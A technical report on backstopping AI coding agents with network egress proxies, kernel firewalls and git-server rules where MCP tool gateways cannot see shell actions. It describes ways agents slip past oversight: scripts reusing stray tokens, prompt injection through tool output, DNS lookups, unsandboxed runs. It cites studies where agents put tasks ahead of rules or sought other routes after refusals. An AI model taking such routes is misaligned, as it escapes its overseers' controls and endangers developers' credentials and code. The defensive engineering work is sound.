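# Network and git policies as backstops for AI coding agents that act outside tool-protocol controls

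## What a coding agent can do, and how much of it a tool gateway sees

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug or updating a library, and the agent works through the project's files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. The access it needs for this work also lets it leak a password, destroy a colleague's work or install something harmful. Companies that use coding agents therefore put controls between the agent and the things it can affect.

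One tool-protocol control is the tool gateway, a service that allows, denies or logs the agent's requests to outside tools. It can act only on requests that reach it, and an agent with a command line can do most of what those tools do without going through the gateway. Rules on the network traffic that leaves the agent's machine can cover some of what the gateway misses, as can rules on changes to shared code in git, the system most software projects use to store their files and history.

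### From the model's request to its effect

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The paper draws on the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The harness runs the loop, records the session, supplies the tools and applies whatever safety checks its makers built.

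Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and then record the fix in the team's issue tracker. When the fix is ready, the model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool, such as "create issue", and arguments for the title and text. The harness recognises the call and delivers it. Many harnesses do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard message format for calling external tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A small program called an MCP server sits between the harness and the tracker, lists the tools it offers, and receives the calls.

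An MCP tool call is a short message in JSON-RPC, a convention by which one program asks another to run a function by sending it structured text. A minimal example from Inventive HQ, a technology vendor's site, contains an identifying number, the method "tools/call", the name of a weather tool and one argument, the city of Dublin. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), every request is self-contained and carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so a program between the sender and the receiver can interpret a message without having seen the earlier ones.

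The gateway is that program in the middle. *GatewayBench* (2026), which compares seven gateways, including Amazon's AgentCore and LiteLLM, describes the gateway as the single endpoint between the agent and the MCP servers. It gathers tools from many servers, selects which ones to offer the model, and passes calls on. For the "create issue" call, it can check whether this agent may use the tool and whether the text contains anything that looks like a password, then forward or refuse the call.

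If the call goes through, the MCP server carries it out with its own credentials. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that the receiving system then authorises the request on the server's identity alone, without information about which agent made the request or why. The tracker therefore cannot make up for a missing earlier check. Its response returns by the same path, the harness adds it to the model's context, and the loop continues.

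### What happens behind a shell command

Most of what a coding agent does never goes through a gateway. Fixing the test meant reading files, editing them and running commands, which a harness normally does itself with built-in tools. The most powerful of these is the shell, which accepts typed commands and starts other programs. The harness starts the command as a process on its own machine without involving an MCP server, so there is no MCP message for a gateway to check.

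A single command to run tests can lead to many other actions, because the test runner loads the project's code, and that code can download a package, connect to a database, call a web service or start git. Each program can start others, and all of them normally run with the developer's own permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* places the loss of control at the point where a command becomes a separate process. A check inside the application can read the tool call before it runs, but the application can't monitor the resulting process or stop it from doing particular things.

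Offering the shell as an MCP tool routes its commands through the gateway, but this is of limited help because the gateway receives only the command string. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a guard that inspects proposed tool calls with a sandbox around the running process. The guard receives the path for a file read, the service name and full content for a web request, and the command string for a shell command. The sandbox receives none of this text, but it controls the files and network connections that the process actually reaches. Singh and Srinivasa present this as a claim about the design, not a measurement, but it follows fairly directly from how the two mechanisms work, because a command that runs a script contains the script's name and not what the script does.

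Several harnesses check command strings separately from any gateway. Codex lets administrators write rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval, based on its opening words. OpenCode, an open-source harness, parses each command so that a user can approve "git commit" with any arguments without approving the rest of git. Pi, another open-source harness, runs its built-in tools with the user's permissions and has no such check. Such checks catch obvious cases, but they too cover only the text of the command.

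### The case for control at the protocol

The best argument for a tool gateway, despite these limits, comes from *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026). Before MCP, each agent framework had its own way of calling tools, so a safety check written for one didn't work for an agent built on another. With MCP, every tool invocation uses the same method whichever framework made it, so one gateway can check them all and changing frameworks no longer evades the check.

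The gateway also sees the details of a call. A network filter may see only a connection to the company's database service, while the gateway can see that the agent is trying to delete records and that the argument is a wildcard. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives this example, in which an agent interprets "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion, and proposes that gateways hold irreversible calls until someone with higher authority approves them.

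Son built a tool gateway that is about as thorough as any that currently exists. It checks each call's format, checks that this class of agent may use the tool, applies a rate limit, searches for known attack phrases, has a language model judge the call, and applies a list of fixed policies. The language model reads the proposed call, and the gateway compares the scores the model gives to "safe" and "dangerous". On 101 sample calls, the full gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 of the 37. The fixed checks took about 11 microseconds per call, and the model's judgement took about a third of a second. Son both built the system and labelled the samples, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but the gap between 30 and 10 is large.

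In one of the misses, the gateway allowed a shell loop that renamed files in a web server's directory. The command looked like tidying up, but in that directory it hid every file of the website. The gateway had received the complete command, but not the context that made it harmful.

The larger weakness, Son acknowledges, is that nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires the harness to run a safety check before it invokes a tool. Nothing in the operating system stops an agent that controls the harness process from skipping one, either. The MCP documentation makes the host, meaning the harness, responsible for enforcing security policies but supplies no mechanism for doing so. Many safety checks are libraries that run inside the agent's process, and Son shows that code in that process can omit the library, replace it or alter its result. A gateway on a separate machine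 is safe from such tampering, but an agent with a shell can still bypass it.

A tool gateway does not provide complete mediation, a principle of computer security. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a page of notes on a classic 1975 paper, reproduces the paper's definition, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. For a coding agent, this means checking every action. An action is unmediated if it takes effect without passing through the tool gateway.

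Son's answer is to move the gateway into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and run agents in a sandbox designed to route all their access to the system through it. The first version of *Governed MCP* claimed that the gateway covered all of 123 paths from agent to system. Son withdrew the claim after a recount listed 59 paths, of which 43 went through the gateway, 10 needed no check, and 6 reached real resources without one. These figures are for an experimental operating system that Son wrote for the purpose. On an ordinary developer's laptop, agents can still bypass the gateway, and the shell gives them the broadest way to do so.

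### How much of an agent's work uses MCP

Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support MCP, including all four from the large model vendors: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. A company that installs a gateway will therefore usually find harnesses that can connect to it. But a harness that supports MCP may still take many of its actions without it. Claude Code has 43 built-in tools, including file editing and the shell, and uses MCP in addition to these for external services.

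Pi does not support MCP, by design. Its documentation tells developers to write command-line programs with instructions for the agent, which runs them through the shell. The broader trend is somewhat similar. Of the eleven harnesses, eight support MCP and nine support "skills", which are folders of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. A skill may well tell the agent to call an MCP tool, but if it tells the agent to run a script instead, the action bypasses the gateway.

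A shell alone is also enough for a lot of programming work. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of roughly 100 lines, gives the model only a shell, and its developers report results on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks in the same range as those of far larger systems. The comparison is loose because developers report their own scores and use different models, but it suggests that a company cannot count on agents needing MCP for their core work. Removing the shell would leave most agents unable to run the code they write.

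### Why agents act outside the gateway

Convenience is probably the most common reason agents bypass the gateway, though none of these studies counts cases. A coding agent has to run its code to see whether it works, and NVIDIA notes that agents increasingly write throwaway scripts to get through a task. Suppose a developer wants to close forty issues, but the tracker's MCP server can close only one at a time. The obvious solution is a short script that calls the tracker's web interface directly, and a human programmer would write the same one. The script needs an access token, which the tracker's own command-line program may have left on the disk. The gateway then has no record of the forty changes, even though no attack was involved.

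A second cause is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads gets it to follow an outsider's instructions. NVIDIA lists repositories, proposed code changes, git histories, agent instruction files, and MCP server responses among the places where such text can appear. Even when a gateway rightly approves a call to an MCP server, the response can contain an instruction that the agent then carries out through the shell.

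The third cause, which needs no outsider, is that an agent may go beyond its instructions to complete its task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules for small test repositories, with the harnesses' permission prompts switched off. Where two of the rules conflicted with the tasks, three agents followed the task and one followed the rule. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran twelve models under enforced restrictions and found that after a refusal some retried, some gave up and some looked for another route. This second result is weaker evidence of overstepping than it sounds, because the restrictions appeared to the agents as ordinary technical failures, with no mention of a policy, and developers want agents to work around such failures.

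Harness makers try to restrain all this with written instructions. Barbaste and colleagues found no system prompt (the standing text a harness gives its model) that permits an agent to push code or rewrite history on its own initiative. According to a tool description in OpenCode, the agent will get an error if it edits a file it has not read, but they found no code that produces this error. They commented that "prompt text is a behavioral wish, not a mechanism".

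### Eight actions

This report refers to the actions below by number and uses them as test cases for each control. Their descriptions use a few git terms. A commit is a saved set of changes. A branch is a named line of commits. Developers usually prepare work on a feature branch and merge it into the main branch, which holds the agreed version. Pushing means sending commits to a server, usually run by a code host such as GitHub, and requesting that a branch be updated to point to them. An automated-build file, kept in the repository, lists the commands the code host runs when the code changes.

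| No. | Action | Usual route past the gateway | What a gateway could read if an MCP tool did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installing a public package | Package manager in the shell | Package name and version |
| 2 | Calling the code host's API with a token found on disk | Script or command-line program | The operation and its arguments; the server would use its own credential |
| 3 | Sending a file to an unknown host | Any program that can open a connection | Address and content |
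| 4 | Pushing a feature branch | Git in the shell | Branch name, perhaps the files |
| 5 | Overwriting the history of the main branch | Git in the shell | Branch name and the request to overwrite |
| 6 | Pushing a commit that contains a key | Git in the shell | The key, if the call includes file contents |
| 7 | Editing an automated-build file | The harness's file editor, or the shell | Path and new text |
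| 8 | Deleting uncommitted local work | Git or a delete command in the shell | Path or command |

A gateway receives no message about any of the eight actions when the agent takes the usual routes. The last column applies only if somebody has built a suitable MCP tool and the agent chooses it. Even then, what the gateway sees depends on the tool's arguments. For action 6, a tool that takes file contents as an argument would expose the key to the gateway, while one that pushes a commit already on the disk would pass along only a branch name.

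Some of the eight actions can be legitimate. Actions 1 and 4 are daily routine, and developers sometimes ask for action 7. A control that blocked all eight would be easy to build, but nobody would keep it on. Action 2 is harder to classify because the token is genuine and the developer might have approved the operation, but nobody gave the agent the token for that purpose.

These cases call for a backstop, a control that still applies when an earlier control missed the action. It has to be placed where the action takes effect, whichever program started it. The test environment of Davidovich and colleagues works this way. Its restrictions apply to the environment rather than the agent, every process the agent starts inherits them from the operating system, and all network traffic leaves through a proxy whose settings the agent cannot change. The git server is a second such place for pushes,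 because it can reject a change however the request was made. Action 7 reaches that server only when someone pushes the edited file, and action 8 never leaves the machine. Actions 1 to 6 all normally need an outside connection, so a backstop on the network can cover the most actions.

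## Making every connection pass one checkpoint

An egress proxy is a server that receives outgoing requests and forwards or refuses each one. It is easy to set up, but getting every program to use it is hard because any program a coding agent starts can open its own network connections.

### Settings that programs can ignore

Many command-line tools read a proxy's address from environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. A harness can set these variables for every command without administrator rights. OpenAI did this in its first Windows sandbox for Codex, a prototype that Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. The prototype pointed the proxy variables at an address where nothing was listening, made git's connections fail, and placed dummy copies of the SSH programs where the shell would find them before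 the real ones. Ordinary tools then failed to connect, and the user had to approve anything that needed the internet.

Wiesen calls this protection "only advisory". A program could ignore the variables, bypass the dummy copies or open a connection directly. Even many legitimate programs contain their own networking code and never read the variables.

OpenAI then turned to the Windows firewall, which applies its rules whether or not a program cooperates. But OpenAI had no suitable way to make a rule match only the sandboxed commands. A rule for the Codex program would not cover the git and Python processes it starts. A rule for Python would also block the developer's own Python programs, and a rule for the developer's account would block the developer's other programs too. The firewall also couldn't match the label that OpenAI had attached to sandboxed commands.

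OpenAI redesigned the Codex sandbox to run the agent's commands under dedicated user accounts (InfoQ, 2026). The sandbox creates two accounts on the machine, and Codex picks one for each command. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one account and does not restrict the other. Setup now requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

A separate account also loses access to the developer's files, because Windows users cannot normally read each other's profile folders. Codex is supposed to be able to read whatever the developer can, so the setup program gives the new accounts read access to the common folders. An access token in an ordinary file, as in action 2, may well still be readable as a result.

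### A checkpoint, step by step

The same approach works on Linux. Davidovich and colleagues document a full version in Boundary-Bench, the software they used for their experiments with agents under enforced restrictions. Their strictest policy allows some traffic, so it combines a firewall with a proxy.

The agent starts under an ordinary user account with no way to become an administrator, since an administrator could delete the firewall rule. Boundary-Bench locks the administrator password, gives the account no right to run commands as an administrator, and sets a kernel flag that stops any program the agent runs from gaining privileges. The agent's attempts to change the firewall then fail with a permission error.

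The kernel records which user each process belongs to, and a firewall rule can refer to that user. In Boundary-Bench, the rule rejects the agent's outgoing traffic unless it goes to the proxy. The proxy listens on the loopback interface, which carries traffic only within the machine.

The proxy runs as a different user, so the rule does not apply to it and it can reach the internet. The separate account also prevents the agent from stopping the proxy or changing its settings. Boundary-Bench runs the proxy as root, the administrator account, but an account with few rights would work equally well and be safer if a malformed request made the proxy do something unintended.

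A new process runs as the same user as the process that started it. If the agent runs a script that starts a package manager, which then runs an installer, all three run as the agent's user and are subject to the same rule, so nobody has to list the programs in advance.

Suppose a script tries action 3, sending a file to an unknown host. If it connects directly, the firewall rejects the attempt and the script gets a "connection refused" error. If it uses the proxy, the proxy checks the host's name against a fixed allowlist of 205 domains and, because the host is not on the list, returns a 403 "forbidden" error. Testers can tell from the error whether the firewall or the proxy refused the request.

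After a domain name passes the first check, the proxy looks up the name's IP address and refuses to connect if the address is in a forbidden range. The forbidden ranges cover private addresses, where companies keep internal services, and the cloud-metadata address, where a cloud machine can read information about itself, often including temporary credentials. Checking the name alone is not enough because the domain's owner decides which address the name points to, so an allowed name could lead to an internal database, by mistake or by design. The proxy must connect to the address it checked, since a second lookup could return a different one.

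Boundary-Bench also blocks the control ports of the cloud service that hosts its sandboxes. Teams can easily forget these ports because they belong to the hosting platform, not the project. Davidovich and colleagues measured the overhead of their policies but not how well the policies resist an attack, so the case for this design rests on how the kernel mechanisms work and on their own probes.

### Other ways to force the route

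Codex's default is simpler, because commands get no internet access unless the user asks for it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that started them. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, an independent blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that Codex puts commands in an isolated network namespace on Linux and uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, to deny outbound connections on macOS.

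Blocking all network access removes the risk of a bad allowlist entry, but it also breaks routine work such as installing a package (action 1) and pushing a feature branch (action 4), so the user has to approve exceptions. Vaughan reports that on Windows, commands that need the network run under the account that has no blocking rules, so one approval can open far more than one destination. A proxy gives finer control, and Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that Codex has included one since version 0.129. It applies domain rules to the outgoing traffic of sandboxed programs.

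Claude Code also uses a proxy, but connects to it through a Unix socket, a channel between two programs on the same machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this socket as the sandbox's only way to the internet. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, checks the requested domain, and prompts the user about new ones. The operating system enforces these limits on scripts and subprocesses too.

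Anthropic argues that network limits and file limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's SSH keys. An agent that can write to any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by altering a file that an unrestricted program later runs. The same applies to the per-user design, so Boundary-Bench makes the system directories read-only.

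In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, another action from the same step could take effect during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that must release each action before it happens. Like an egress proxy, such a gate is useful only if programs cannot bypass it, and Khan ranks three ways to ensure this.

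Wherever the kernel supports it, Khan recommends checking each connection with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. Khan attached four of these programs to a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. The programs check new connections and messages sent without a connection, over both IPv4 and IPv6, and allow only traffic to the gate's address. Any other attempt gets a permission error. Khan prefers this method because it leaves the rest of the machine's network setup unchanged.

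The next option is an isolated network namespace, which gives one group of processes a separate copy of the kernel's network setup. Khan's namespace has only a loopback interface, and the gate runs inside the namespace. Connections to outside addresses fail because there is no route to them. This option is better where a team can accept complete isolation, or where the kernel doesn't support the checks.

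Khan puts programming discipline last. With this method, developers wrap each tool in code that calls the gate, and a scanner looks for tools they forgot. It fails open, because a forgotten tool runs unchecked and nobody notices. Under either kernel method, the same mistake fails closed. The tool's first outside connection produces an error, which the developer investigates like any other bug. I think this is the best reason to prefer kernel enforcement, because it holds no matter how often developers forget.

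The ranking is based on Khan's own demonstrations and doesn't cover programs that gain administrator rights or exploit a flaw in the kernel. The network controls also don't stop a confined program from passing data through a shared file, a local socket or shared memory to an unconfined program, which could send it out. In Khan's test, adding a filter on requests to the kernel blocked all three local channels, which had worked without it.

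Khan's ranking does not include Boundary-Bench's firewall. The firewall is most like the eBPF check, because the agent stays on the machine's ordinary network and the kernel checks each connection. It identifies processes by user rather than by control group. It needs only standard firewall software, so it is probably the easiest kernel method for a small team to set up on Linux.

### Name lookups are traffic too

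Before connecting to a host, a program usually has to look up the numerical address for the host's name. It sends a query to a domain name system (DNS) resolver, which forwards it to the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner controls that server and can read the queries it receives. A lookup can therefore carry a small amount of text to an outsider even if the firewall blocks the connection that would have followed, so blocking action 3 requires controlling lookups as well as connections.

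A firewall rule that checks only new connections may miss DNS lookups, which usually travel over UDP, a protocol that sends messages without first opening a connection. Many machines also run a local resolver that forwards lookups to outside servers under its own user account. If the firewall exempts all traffic within the machine, the agent's programs can send lookups to this resolver, which is not subject to the rule for the agent's user.

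The usual remedy is to let the proxy do the lookups. A program that uses a web proxy can send it the host's name, and the proxy can check that name against the allowlist before looking it up. The agent's programs then don't need a resolver, so the firewall can block their access to one.

Khan's eBPF programs fit this arrangement because they check individual UDP messages as well as connections. A loopback-only namespace also works because it has no route to an outside resolver. Boundary-Bench's firewall rule rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy. This should include DNS lookups, although Davidovich and colleagues don't list a lookup among the bypass attempts.

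### Programs outside the restriction

An agent's child processes inherit its restrictions, but services that are already running do not, so any requests they carry out for the agent use their own network access. The firewall for Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, is an example of how large this gap can be.

This firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It does not cover MCP servers or the steps that set up the agent's machine, and it works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

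Because the firewall does not cover MCP servers, a network rule cannot replace a tool gateway. If an MCP server can fetch web pages, the agent can use it to reach a host that the firewall would block for a shell command. Blocking that request requires a gateway that checks the call or a separate network rule for the server. Claude Code has a similar gap because it applies its sandbox to the Bash tool. Anthropic notes that the same sandbox software can also enclose MCP servers, but a team has to set this up itself.

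The firewall doesn't apply to setup steps, which run before the agent does. Setup often installs packages, which can run their own code during installation. GitLab, another code host, has the same gap in its agent platform. It runs a project's setup script outside the sandbox, where the script can read every environment variable, including the access token of the user who started the run. Anyone who can change the script can affect what runs in other people's sessions. GitLab reads the settings file that contains the script only from the project's default branch, normally the main one, and advises projects to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to the file. An agent's edit to that file deserves the same suspicion as action 7, editing an automated-build file.

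When the Copilot firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where developers review a proposed change. The warning lists the blocked address and the command that made the request. This helps reviewers, but a pull request without warnings shows only that the firewall blocked nothing. An MCP server could have contacted other hosts without triggering a warning.

Unix sockets can open a similar gap. GitLab's sandbox has a setting, off by default, that gives the agent access to every Unix socket on the host. These sockets connect the agent to programs outside the sandbox, a few of which can start containers or use stored keys. GitLab recommends the setting only when it is necessary and the environment is trusted.

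### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the sandbox that protects GitLab's agent runs, which it calls flows. Each flow takes place on a runner, a machine that carries out automated jobs. The sandbox uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox software. It takes effect only if that software is in the container image (the package of files from which the job starts) and the job has permission to create namespaces.

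If either is missing, GitLab still runs the flow by default. It writes a warning to the job log, but the network settings no longer apply, and the agent can reach anything the runner can reach. The allowlist on the settings page still looks the same. GitLab warns that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected", and the agent's behaviour is unlikely to reveal the problem, since an agent without restrictions will tend to hit fewer errors.

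Some security measures make this failure more likely. Certain Linux systems forbid ordinary users to create namespaces because the feature has a history of security flaws, but a sandbox that runs without administrator rights may depend on it. An administrator who tightens the host's security can disable the agent's sandbox by accident. On Linux, Codex has the same dependency, and OpenAI says that Codex displays a warning at startup when it cannot create the namespace it needs. A developer at a terminal may well notice the warning, but it will probably go unread in the log of an automated job that succeeded.

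GitLab made the sandbox generally available in version 18.8 and added an option to refuse unprotected runs in version 19.6. With the option on, a job fails if the sandbox can't start, and individual projects can't override this. The check looks for the sandbox command inside the job, but a project with its own image or setup script controls which program that command runs. GitLab acknowledges this weakness and therefore doesn't promise isolation for such projects.

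For jobs that may run unprotected, it advises restricting traffic where they run, with a firewall on the runner or a network policy in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. I recommend this outer rule even to teams that turn on the refusal option, because the rule applies whether or not the sandbox starts, and nothing in the project's own files can turn it off.

Vendors have a reason to let work continue when a sandbox fails. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records a June incident in which a change to the default configuration stopped sandboxed runs from starting. The sandbox's proxy could not handle WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open, so new projects with default settings could not use the agent until GitLab released a fix. A few failures like this could persuade a team to turn the sandbox off. Even so, some vendors choose to stop the work.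 For example, NVIDIA's sandbox for the Deep Agents harness does not start if the system cannot enforce the file restrictions.

### Testing a setup

Boundary-Bench offers a good model for tests. Before each agent starts, its probes attempt operations that the policy forbids, then try to get around the restrictions, and finally confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the environment and creates a new one. A team can do much the same with a short script that runs in the agent's shell:

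| Test | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Request an unlisted domain with an ordinary tool | Refusal from the proxy | The allowlist is not in force |
| Repeat with a program that ignores proxy settings | Refused or unreachable | The proxy settings are only advisory |
| Connect to a numerical address on an unusual port | Refused or unreachable | The rule covers only names or common ports |
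| Repeat from a process that another process started | The same refusals | Child processes escape the restriction |
| Request a private address and the cloud-metadata address | Refused | Internal services or credentials are exposed |
| Look up an unlisted name | No answer, and no query leaves the machine | Lookups bypass the proxy |
| Download a file from a listed domain | Success | The setup blocks legitimate work |

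Many teams will try only the first test, but even a purely advisory setup passes it, because ordinary tools use the proxy settings. The last test checks that a permitted request succeeds. Without it, the refusals mean little, because every forbidden request also fails when the machine's network is down. For name lookups, the team should also watch the traffic from outside the sandbox, since a query can leave the machine even if no answer comes back.

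These tests cover only the place where they run. A team that uses MCP servers or setup steps should repeat the tests from each of those, and should expect some to fail on products with the gaps described above. GitLab suggests testing with a flow that prints its own evidence, which uses the same image, runner and permissions as real work. The tests should run at the start of every session, because a new image or a different runner can remove the sandbox without any change to the network settings. If a test fails, the agent should not start.

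## Deciding which connections to allow

A proxy that receives all of an agent's traffic needs rules for what to let through. The rules can use only what the proxy can read in a request, which ranges from only an IP address to the name of the file the request would change. More specific rules stop more of the eight actions, but they take more setup and break more programs.

### Addresses, names and programs

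The coarsest rule allows or refuses connections to an IP address and a port, the number that identifies a service on the machine at that address. Any firewall can apply such a rule without decrypting traffic or changing anything in the sandbox. The rule works well for an internal database at a fixed address but poorly for public services. Large sites change their addresses often, and unrelated sites share addresses through the same hosting company, so a rule that allows connections to a package registry may also allow connections to other websites.

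Domain names are more stable, and most allowlists consist of them. Reading the name doesn't require decryption either, because a program that wants an encrypted connection through a web proxy first sends a plain-text CONNECT request with the host's name and port.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows OpenShell, the company's sandbox software for agents, refusing a connection. The user runs curl, a common download program, against GitHub's API before adding any rules. Curl reports a 403 error, and the log records the host, the port, the program and the reason, "no matching network policy".

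The log names the program because OpenShell's rules also list which programs may use each destination, so git can be allowed to reach the code host while curl is not. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell fingerprints each program's file when the program first runs and refuses the connection if the file later changes. A rule can also match a program's ancestors, meaning the programs that started it, so if an administrator lists the harness for a destination, every script the agent runs through the harness can use that destination too.

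A domain rule stops action 3, sending a file to an unknown host. It can also restrict action 1 to chosen package registries, though not to particular packages. Action 2 and the pushes in actions 4 to 6 all go to the code host, so a domain rule can only allow them all or block them all, including the routine pushes that developers want.

### Reading encrypted requests

The proxy needs the HTTP method and path to distinguish a read from a write on the same host. The method is the word at the start of a web request that indicates the type of action. By convention, GET reads data, POST and PUT create or change it, and DELETE removes it. The path is the part of the web address after the host's name, and on a code host's API it usually includes the repository.

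Both are inside the encrypted part of the connection, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again (TLS termination). When a program in OpenShell starts an encrypted connection, the proxy recognises the first bytes and answers in place of the real server. It presents a certificate for the requested host, signed by a certificate authority that OpenShell created for this sandbox alone. The program accepts the certificate because OpenShell has added that authority to the program's trusted list. The proxy can then read the request, apply the rules, and open a second encrypted connection to the real server.

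Most of the difficulty is with certificates. OpenShell sets six environment variables that tell curl, git, Node and other common tools to trust its certificate authority. Java normally ignores these variables because it keeps its own list of trusted authorities. A program that ignores them rejects the proxy's certificate and cannot connect until somebody configures it separately. It at least fails safely, unlike a program that ignores proxy settings and connects directly.

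Some services also require the client to present its own certificate, which doesn't work through a proxy that has replaced the connection. For these services, and for traffic that isn't HTTP, OpenShell has a setting that skips decryption for a single destination, so the proxy relays the contents without reading them.

Rules based on method and path are still too coarse for GraphQL, a type of API in which every request normally goes to the same path and the operation is in the body. A GraphQL "query" reads data and a "mutation" changes it, but programs usually send both with POST. OpenShell can parse the body and apply rules to the operation type and the requested fields.

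| The rule refers to | What it can tell apart | Main cost | Actions it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | One machine from another | Addresses change, and unrelated sites share them | 3 |
| Domain name | One service from another | Upkeep of the list | 3; 1 from unlisted registries; 2 and 4 to 6 only by blocking the code host |
| Method and path | Reads from writes, one repository from another | Certificates, and programs that reject them | The above, and 2 when it writes or reaches for another repository |
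| Request body | One operation from another at the same path | A parser for each format, with size limits | The above, and 2 through GraphQL |

A rule based on method and path can distinguish a git push from a download, but not a harmless push from a harmful one. The table omits actions 7 and 8 because they don't need a network connection.

### Read access to one repository

Suppose an agent has to read issues and files in a repository called "shop", owned by a company called "acme", through GitHub's API. It has no reason to change anything there or to read the company's other repositories. An OpenShell rule for this could look as follows:

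```yaml
read_one_repository:
  binaries:
    - { path: /usr/bin/curl }
  endpoints:
    - host: api.github.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      rules:
        - allow: { method: GET, path: "/repos/acme/shop/**" }
      enforcement: enforce
```

The "protocol" line makes OpenShell check individual requests. Without it, OpenShell would compare only the host, port and program, then allow any method and path. The asterisks match any characters, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* explains that they can match across slashes, so the rule covers the repository's issues, files and branches. The slash before the asterisks is needed because a pattern ending in "shop**" would also match a repository called "shop-payroll".

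The last line is easy to leave out, but without it OpenShell defaults to logging violations of request rules and forwarding the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to learn what the agent's normal traffic looks like, then switching to enforcement once the rules fit. If a team forgets to switch, writes it believes are blocked will still go through.

With the rule in force, a GET request for the shop's issues goes through. A GET for the issues of "acme/payroll" fails, even with a token that GitHub would accept, because the path doesn't match. A PUT that would save a file in the shop repository fails because the method doesn't match.

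NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* prints the log entry for a refused PUT. In this tutorial, a user asks Claude Code to write a short script and push it to GitHub. OpenShell's default policy allows reads across GitHub's API but no writes, so the proxy blocks the attempt:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| l7_action | PUT | The method, here a request to save a file |
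| l7_target | `/repos/<org>/<repo>/contents/hello_world.py` | The repository and the file |
| l7_decision | deny | The proxy refused the request |
| dst_host, dst_port | api.github.com, 443 | The connection itself was allowed |
| l7_protocol | rest | The proxy inspected the HTTP request |
| policy | github_rest_api | The entry in the policy that applied |
| l7_deny_reason | PUT to this path "not permitted by policy" | No rule allows this method here |

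"L7" is short for layer 7, the network layer at which HTTP works. The write in the tutorial failed because the request never reached GitHub, even though the user had already pasted a valid token into the conversation. GitHub can also return a 403 error when a token lacks a permission, so without the log, a developer might well issue a more powerful token. That would not fix the problem and would leave a more dangerous secret in the sandbox.

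The example rule blocks GitHub's GraphQL API, which breaks parts of GitHub's command-line program. NVIDIA's reference policy for the tutorial instead allows all GraphQL queries and three harmless kinds of mutation. But OpenShell's GraphQL rules can match only an operation's type, name and top-level fields, not the repository being accessed. Under that policy a query could apparently read any repository the token can read, so the token must also be limited to one repository.

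The permissions granted by a policy's entries also combine. The same reference policy lists GitHub's API a second time, among the hosts for Python's package tools, with no request rules. A team that wants a read-only rule to hold has to check every entry that names the host.

### What the vendors' lists contain

Few teams write their allowlist from scratch. GitHub turns on a recommended list by default for Copilot's cloud agent so that it can download dependencies. The list covers the package repositories of systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, container registries such as Docker Hub, and the package registries of twelve programming languages. It also includes common certificate authorities, which programs contact to check certificates, and the hosts that supply web browsers for automated testing. The hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub stay open even when the list is off.

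More surprisingly, GitHub's *Copilot allowlist reference* includes the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Boundary-Bench forbids addresses of this kind. How much the entry matters depends on whether the service gives out credentials on the machines that run Copilot.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels of network access for Claude Code's cloud sessions. "None" blocks network access, "Trusted" allows a default list of domains, "Full" allows any domain, and "Custom" allows the user's own list, with or without the defaults. New users start with Trusted. The default list includes npm, PyPI and other package registries, Ubuntu's mirrors and several container registries. It also allows much more than package installation requires, including three code hosts, monitoring services, and wildcard entries for Amazon's and Google's clouds, where any customer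 can rent storage.

Even the "None" setting leaves some routes open. GitHub operations go through a separate proxy, Claude Code keeps its connection to Anthropic, and traffic for MCP connectors travels through Anthropic's servers. Enabling a connector therefore allows a destination that isn't on any allowlist.

The two vendors differ most in who may extend the list. Until April 2026, each repository's administrators configured Copilot's firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced that an organisation's administrators can now turn the firewall and the recommended list on or off everywhere, add entries for all repositories, and stop repositories from adding their own. Each repository still decides by default, so a company gains central control only when an organisation administrator changes the settings.

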